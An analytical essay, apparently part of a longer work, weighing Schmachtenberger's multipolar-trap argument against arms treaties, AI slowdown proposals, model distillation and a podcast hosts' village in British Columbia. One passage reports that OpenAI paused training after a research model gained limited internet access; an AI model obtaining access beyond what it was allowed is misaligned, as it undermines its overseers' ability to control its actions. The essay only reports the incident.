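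But only half of his prediction came true. He expects everyone to cheat, but the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, did not restart its programme. The Soviet Union also did not win a war with its secret advantage. Plagues are hard to aim, and America still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state can safely keep a treaty that its rival may be breaking if the forbidden weapon would not decide a war.

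### Autonomous weapons and the US–China talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia opposed. A year later the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution. The slow progress fits Schmachtenberger's prediction that states would avoid signing.

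The votes fit less well with his claim that nobody wants these weapons. A government may oppose a ban because it fears that others will cheat, or because it thinks the weapons will help it win. In the second case it isn't in a trap, and better assurance that others will comply won't change its mind. Checking compliance would also be harder than it was for missiles, because a software update that satellites can't see can turn a drone that needs a human operator into one that doesn't.

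Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Voice of America, November 2026). No written statement from the talks included that agreement. At a summit in September, the two countries had set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026).

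A spoken promise achieves little, even between parties that would both prefer restraint. In the stag hunt above, a tribe that plans to cut the forest gets 2 if its neighbour preserves and only 1 if the neighbour cuts too. A tribe therefore gains by promising to preserve whether or not it means to, and a sensible neighbour will discount the promise. An incident channel is more useful, because each side can compare the other's reports with its own intelligence. Some researchers are trying to work out what a fuller agreement would involve. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), for example, interviewed the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about a proposal called Plan A and how the United States and China might agree to slow AI development.

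### Companies that say they would slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

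If these people mean what they say, the race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, because they would hold back if their competitors had to do the same. The notes to The Great Simplification's *Ep 233*, an interview with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, also list the multipolar trap alongside the condition that everyone has to stop at once. The employees' letter is the more convincing evidence because many signatories could lose money if development slowed, whereas a chief executive may also want rules that burden smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

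Companies' unilateral decisions are easier to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics have held this against it, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026). This would be expected in a multipolar trap, because a company that stops alone loses ground while the race continues. It would also be expected if the company were simply ambitious, but Anthropic had made the commitments voluntarily, and it is hard to see why a company would later abandon them if keeping them had no downside.

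OpenAI has briefly paused its own work without needing any competitor to agree. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. The danger was inside OpenAI's own systems, and an eleven-day pause delayed it little, so the episode shows that a company can stop for a short repair despite competition. It is almost no evidence of whether a company would pause for a year.

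These events support Schmachtenberger's explanation of why companies race more than they support his view of what would stop them. The unilateral commitment failed, as he would expect. But the proposals from the employees and Amodei would let the companies keep competing under a common limit, much as Törbel limited its villagers' cows.

### How long a lead lasts

Schmachtenberger says that rivals copy any advantage once someone uses it. This is also an argument against racing, because the winner's lead would not last. He says a country can preserve an advantage by never using it, but then the advantage is only potential. His example is nuclear weapons, which spread more slowly than he implies. Nine countries have them after eighty years, some countries that could build them have chosen not to, and South Africa dismantled the ones it built.

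Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, offers a faster test in AI. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said Washington considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

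Either account supports Schmachtenberger's distinction between using an advantage and holding it back, because nobody can distil a model without access to its outputs. But although each model loses its advantage as others copy it, a company may keep its lead by continually releasing better ones. If a follower is always six months behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable, and the absolute gap keeps growing. Schmachtenberger's belief in exponential technology therefore weakens his claim that leads disappear.

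The disagreement in the Reuters report also matters for any pause. If distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up, an American slowdown would slow them too, since they would have less to copy, but they could overtake if it is a minor factor. Fast copying also lowers the reward for winning the race, an effect Schmachtenberger does not mention. A lone cutter whose payoff falls from 4 to 2 is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

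### What he has said about AI since 2023

In talks from 2023 and 2024, Schmachtenberger kept the idea of the multipolar trap but became more willing to consider agreements. He applied the idea to AI development in *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a conversation with the science communicator Liv Boeree, who used "Moloch" as another name for the trap in her *TED talk on Moloch and AI*. On The Great Simplification, in a conversation that Resilience dates to 4 May 2023, he said that "agreement is a way out of a multipolar trap". A state can protect a forest because it is stronger than any logging company, he said, but nations have no authority above them and cannot be sure that others are complying. He gave OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of organizations that began with safety in mind and were soon racing, though he wrongly called OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft. On the same podcast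 a year later, he called the argument that "we can't stop it because of races" the most extreme motivated reasoning he had ever seen, because it lets people build something they consider deadly without feeling responsible. He wanted developers to prove that a technology is safe if it might do irreversible harm. In 2018, he had said that nobody could get the world to stop making such technologies. His later position is easier to defend, because people who are certain that everyone else will cheat have no reason to keep an agreement themselves.

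## New ways to coordinate, and what the hosts made of them

Schmachtenberger wants to replace win-lose competition with arrangements in which people do well by helping one another. People would share things instead of owning them, find out what everyone needs before proposing a decision, and form groups that become more capable as they grow. A small society would try all this first, and others would copy it. Ivanova and Gilliland liked the vision but raised several serious objections.

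### Sharing carts and cars

In the 2018 Future Thinkers conversation, Schmachtenberger uses the supermarket as his model for sharing. A shop may serve 10,000 people a month but have only 200 of them inside at its busiest, so about 220 shopping carts are enough, including spares. Customers don't bring their own carts, and they don't resent each other for using one.

An anti-rivalrous arrangement goes further, because one person's access also benefits the others. Someone who takes a shared car to a music studio may record a song that everybody can hear, so her neighbours have a reason to want her to have the car, though that depends on what she does with it. Some things stay scarce however people share them, such as a house by the sea or an hour of a good surgeon's time.

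Schmachtenberger told Future Thinkers in the 2016–17 episode that private cars stand idle 95 per cent of the time. He concluded that a shared fleet large enough for peak hours would need about a twentieth as many cars. This confuses the average with the peak. If 100 cars each drive 5 per cent of the time, five are on the road on average, but far more at rush hour. In a 2014 simulation by the engineers Daniel Fagnant and Kara Kockelman, one shared self-driving car could replace about eleven private ones, though total driving rose by roughly 10 per cent. Metal use would fall by less than the number of cars, since a car that drives all day wears out sooner.

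### The bridge and the owls

Schmachtenberger complains that democracy starts with a proposal. For example, commuters might want a bridge that other people oppose because it would kill the local owls and damage a fishery. A vote only decides which side loses. He told Future Thinkers that such contests always polarize people and that the polarization eventually ends in war.

He would first ask what everyone cares about and then look for a design. The builders might find a site without owls or use pontoon boats. If most of the traffic belonged to one company, that company could move instead. He compares this to how the brain combines the views from two eyes to perceive depth. He calls a solution that meets everyone's needs a "synergistic satisfier".

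This is good advice, though less novel than he suggests. Since 1970, American law has required federal agencies to consider alternatives to environmentally damaging projects. In 2015 Taiwan's government used an online tool called Polis to help work out rules for Uber. People voted on each other's statements, and the software picked out those that opposing camps both accepted. As for war, the Swiss vote on several national questions a year and have not had a civil war since 1847.

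The case is harder when the only suitable site for the bridge is where the owls live. The commuters and the conservationists have interests of their own, unlike two eyes in one body. Somebody then has to decide, and Schmachtenberger doesn't say how. Requiring everyone to agree would let any one person block the bridge, and letting a majority decide would bring back the vote he objects to.

### Groups that improve as they grow

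Schmachtenberger wants groups whose ability to understand and decide grows "at least linearly" with their membership, so that nobody gains by deserting or exploiting them. The cities that Geoffrey West studied are a useful test. West and his colleagues found that a city's economic output grows roughly as *N*^1.15, where *N* is its population, so doubling the population raises output per head by about 11 per cent. An exponent of 0.9 would lower it by about 7 per cent, and West found that companies do show this kind of decline. The finding for cities is disputed. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues redrew the boundaries of English and Welsh cities in thousands of ways and reported in 2015 that most measures grew only in proportion to population, though even that would satisfy Schmachtenberger's condition.

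So cities may already be large groups that meet his standard, and their residents compete for jobs, homes and customers. But they are not a complete answer, because output is a poor measure of wisdom. West also found that serious crime rises faster than a city's population.

The example also shows a second difficulty, which is that making a group more productive discourages people from leaving it but not from cheating it. Schmachtenberger treats both as forms of defection. A Londoner who earns far more than she would in a village may have no wish to leave, yet she would still gain by dodging her taxes, because she would keep the benefits of living there as well as the money she owed.

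### His change of mind about incentives

At first Schmachtenberger wanted to solve the problem of cheating by making selfish behaviour also help others. In the 2016–17 episode of Future Thinkers, he said that everyone's incentives must be "perfectly aligned" with the well-being of everyone else and of the commons, and he called for the same thing in 2017. Near the end of the 2018 series, he told Future Thinkers, "I got this wrong at first". He still thought society should remove incentives that reward harm, but he now said a good future would have "no system of structural incentive".

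His reason is that whoever sets up a reward has already decided what other people should do. The reward gets them to act on that person's judgement instead of their own, so the group loses whatever they might have noticed. He says cells in a body manage without such rewards, because each responds to its surroundings and what makes sense for it is also good for its neighbours. He accepts better incentives as a temporary measure.

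There is some evidence that rewards and penalties can crowd out good motives. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for the extra time. The number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

But the comparison with cells is misleading. Most cells kill themselves if they stop receiving survival signals from their neighbours, and the immune system destroys many that turn cancerous. Even for shopping carts, many supermarkets require a coin deposit that customers get back when they return the cart. The villagers of Törbel and Hirano, who kept their common land for centuries, had rules and penalties too.

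Schmachtenberger also reintroduces a reward in his future society, where people would gain status only through what they create. But status is scarce, and this causes trouble. In his example, a basketball player who might be named most valuable player takes a shot when he should pass. Inventors who wanted recognition would have a similar reason to keep a promising idea from their colleagues.

### Tokens for trees

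Gilliland had raised a more conventional remedy with Schmachtenberger in the 2017 Future Thinkers episode. An earlier guest, Vince Meens, had suggested creating digital tokens for the things a living tree provides, such as oxygen. Gilliland asked whether people could then pursue those tokens as they now pursue money, so that markets would protect the tree.

"I don't think so," Schmachtenberger answered. He said that as long as people hold separate accounts and compete to fill them, those who start with more will find it easier to get more, and speculators will build complicated financial products on top. But he said tokens could help during a transition.

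His warning about inequality is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the tree would be cut down. In 1995 the United States began limiting power companies' total emissions of sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, and letting the companies trade permits to emit it. By 2010 emissions had fallen by more than half, partly because of later rules, and the companies still competed. The limit protected the air no matter who held the permits. A token for oxygen with no limit on felling would be a much weaker protection, and it wouldn't account for the birds.

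Gilliland could also have pointed out that Schmachtenberger had recently suggested something similar. In the 2016–17 episode, he told Future Thinkers that people should measure environmental costs with sensors and include them in economic decisions.

An older objection applies to the whole plan. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices let people act on knowledge that no single person has. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less without needing to know why. A society without trade needs some other way to do this. Schmachtenberger's nearest answer, in 2017, was a network of sensors in air, soil and fisheries, with deep-learning systems to combine the data. That could show how many fish are left but not how much people would give up to eat them, and a price reflects both.

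### Human nature and the people in charge

Ivanova doubted that any design could overcome human nature. She suggested to Schmachtenberger in 2017 that living things are essentially replicators, and that communism may have failed because it went against this. He replied that communism was badly designed and had suppressed good parts of human nature, including the desire for freedom. He told Future Thinkers that most of what people call human nature is conditioning. Human babies take a year to walk, while foals take minutes, because humans are born unfinished and adapt to whatever society they find. Armed groups have turned ordinary children into brutal soldiers, while Buddhist cultures have taught millions of people not to harm insects.

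His best evidence against the replicator theory is that people have fewer children as they become richer and better educated. He overstates it by saying that Denmark's population, like Japan's, is shrinking, but birth rates in both countries are below replacement level. The Buddhist example is much weaker, because in the weeks before the episode came out, the army of Myanmar, a mostly Buddhist country, drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims across the border.

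People are clearly adaptable, but his argument requires more than that, because he says good choices become necessary everywhere as dangerous technology spreads. Even if education made all but one person in a million trustworthy, about 8,000 dangerous people would remain, and his society would still need some way to stop them.

Ivanova then asked how the change could begin when time is short and the people who create economic systems "are not very enlightened at the moment". Schmachtenberger agreed that the present system rewards people who can switch off their empathy. He hoped they would come to see that nobody can win the current game for much longer, and that a cooperative world would give even the richest better medicine and technology, while taking away only their advantage over everyone else. He said he had seen many people in powerful positions reach this view.

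But they may want that advantage. By his own account, the system selects people who care about winning, so it is odd to rely on them to give the advantage up. Converting a few of them would not be enough either, because a chief executive who decides that the race is ruinous still has competitors and shareholders. Unilateral pauses in AI development are difficult for the same reason.

### Surviving warlike neighbours

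Ivanova's best question, in the last part of the 2018 series, was how a civilization that isn't built to win wars could survive those that are. She had been reading Carl Jung's account of a Native American people who seemed serene and at one with nature but had been vulnerable to Western invaders.

Schmachtenberger answered by distinguishing power, the ability to beat others, from strength, the ability not to be beaten. A healthy body can fend off a virus without being able to beat anyone up. His new society would need strength, but rivals would copy any weapon or information technology it relied on and use it against the society. He said that only coherence, by which he means people sharing what they know and making decisions together, "cannot be weaponized", because anyone who copied it would be joining in.

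He expects coherence to make the society more inventive too. He says nobody today can legally build the best possible computer because rival companies own different parts of the knowledge. That is too strong, since companies routinely license each other's patents, but secrecy and duplicated research do waste effort. A society that pooled its knowledge could sell the results abroad. Its neighbours would come to depend on it, ask how it did so well, and adopt its methods.

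Schmachtenberger's own account of the history of rivalry contradicts the claim about coherence. In 2017 he told Future Thinkers that members of early tribes had to be "very coherent with each other" to compete with other tribes, including in war. Armies still train soldiers to trust each other for this reason. A 2007 simulation by the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles suggests that this connection may be a product of evolution. Neither generosity towards one's own group nor hostility to outsiders did well alone, but the two could evolve together through conflict between groups.

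Schmachtenberger could reply that such groups are only partly coherent. He says that competition with outsiders spreads inwards, until government agencies undermine each other over budgets. A people who had given up rivalry would not want to attack anyone. But then coherence is harmless only in people who are already peaceful, and a conqueror could copy their teamwork without becoming peaceful.

An aggressor could also use the society's inventions against it. Earlier in the series, Schmachtenberger had warned that everyone will use a new technology "for all purposes". If his society exported better batteries or medicines, an aggressor could supply its army with them. Other countries' dependence on these inventions might not protect the society either. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 largely because Kuwait had oil, and a country might similarly prefer seizing the society's laboratories to trading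 with it. The society would probably need conventional defences or a strong ally, at least until much of the world had joined it.

### "Kind of but not really"

Ivanova then asked whether anyone was building prototypes. Schmachtenberger replied, "Kind of but not really." He said some communities had better farming, schooling or ways of settling disputes, but they still bought computers from Apple and flew on Boeings. He wanted a "full stack" civilization that could supply everything itself, with no banks, politicians, lawyers or judges as we know them.

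His candid answer leaves the size of the prototype unclear. He had said earlier that it took six continents to make his computer. A society that made its own computers without the outside world would have to be enormous, and a small one would still depend on the economy it was meant to replace. Abolishing official positions also has risks. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s, the American feminist Jo Freeman described women's groups that had rejected formal leadership. Circles of friends ended up running them, and because these leaders held no official position, the other members had no way to remove them.

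One of the few details he gave was that he would keep separate accounts for atoms, energy and bits, because the planet has a fixed stock of atoms, sunlight brings a limited amount of energy each day, and people can copy software almost for free. If one currency buys all three, he argued, investors will favour software and neglect the physical things it needs. But programmers need food, so the society he proposes would still have to decide how much food their work entitles them to, or feed them regardless.

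Neither host asked about this. When Schmachtenberger said "there is actual architecture here", they did not ask to see it, and Gilliland responded to the plan with "That's so exciting". They never asked how long the transition would take, what result would show that the design had failed, or whether anyone had tested part of it. They had a commercial relationship with his company, but they were also plainly enthusiastic, and Ivanova's questions about war and prototypes were fairly tough.

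### From sovereignty to Game B

The hosts spent much of the following year on the individual side of these questions. In Future Thinkers' *Self Sovereignty with Mike Gilliland and Euvie Ivanova*, released in September 2018, Gilliland defined sovereignty as having exclusive control of your own mind and life. Ivanova added the ability to make sense of events and choose accordingly. Gilliland also complained that democracy lets 51 per cent of people bully the other 49, which sounds like Schmachtenberger's criticism, though he could not remember where he had heard it. When the hosts returned to sovereignty in 2019, Future Thinkers credited their framework to Jordan Greenhall, Schmachtenberger's colleague at Neurohacker Collective.

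The hosts acknowledge Schmachtenberger's influence on their November 2018 episode about *Finite and Infinite Games*, by the religious scholar James Carse. Ivanova told listeners at the start that he had recommended the book on the show. People play a finite game to win and an infinite game to keep playing. Gilliland gives the example of a parent who beats the children at Monopoly every time, until they no longer want to play.

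The hosts drew a milder lesson from the book than Schmachtenberger, who claimed that rivalrous games necessarily cause harm. Ivanova said that a football match works well because everyone accepts the rules, and that an infinite game can contain many finite ones. On this view, a society can keep its contests as long as none of them threatens the whole. That is a more workable goal than ending rivalry, and it better fits the evidence from fisheries, pastures and the ozone treaty.

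In February 2019 the hosts devoted an episode to collective intelligence and how a society could handle conflicting values. A conference on distributed governance in Berlin, where they had spoken, inspired the episode, according to the show notes from Future Thinkers (2021). That September they interviewed Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, about Game B, a movement that hopes to replace today's competitive social order, which its members call Game A. Rutt returned in December 2020 to discuss practical steps towards Game B. Future Thinkers now describes the podcast as being about evolution "towards a Game B society".

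The hosts were already interested in alternatives to capitalism, so this direction did not come entirely from Schmachtenberger. Future Thinkers lists them as speakers at a March 2017 conference of the Zeitgeist Movement, which wants to replace money with shared resources. Schmachtenberger recommended one of the Zeitgeist films on their show seven months later.

### The village in British Columbia

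In August 2019 Ivanova and Gilliland told listeners they wanted to open a retreat centre. By September 2020 the plan had become a "smart village" in the Kootenays, a mountainous part of British Columbia, where they hoped to combine technology, farming, education and community life. In early March 2021 they were still asking for help finding land. On 28 April Future Thinkers announced a new 400-acre site with a private lake, two creeks, a forest, a golf course and a camp with 80 places for visitors. The hosts' biography on Future Thinkers dates the crowdfunded purchase to 2020, but the announcements make 2021 more likely.

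The village resembles the partial prototypes that Schmachtenberger described. The hosts planned to experiment with housing, business structures and social organization, and wanted a worldwide network of such places. They credited permaculture, biomimicry (design that imitates nature) and indigenous thinking for the approach, and did not name him as its source.

The village's funding shows how hard it is to leave the old economy behind. The land had to be paid for, and the hosts invited people to invest. In June 2021 they began selling NFTs, which are unique digital tokens, and they also use an NFT to give people access to the village. Buyers value NFTs partly because they are rare, whereas Schmachtenberger wanted access that did not depend on scarcity. He had, however, allowed tokens a role in the transition.

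The hosts have lived in British Columbia since 2021 with their two children. Future Thinkers lists their report on the first year, *Hard Lessons From The First Year at The Village*, above all the podcast episodes. It says the village is still under construction and presents it as a "living lab" for designing a regenerative civilization. The village's neighbours have not yet copied it, and a few households on a former campsite could provide little evidence about whether nations would copy such a society.
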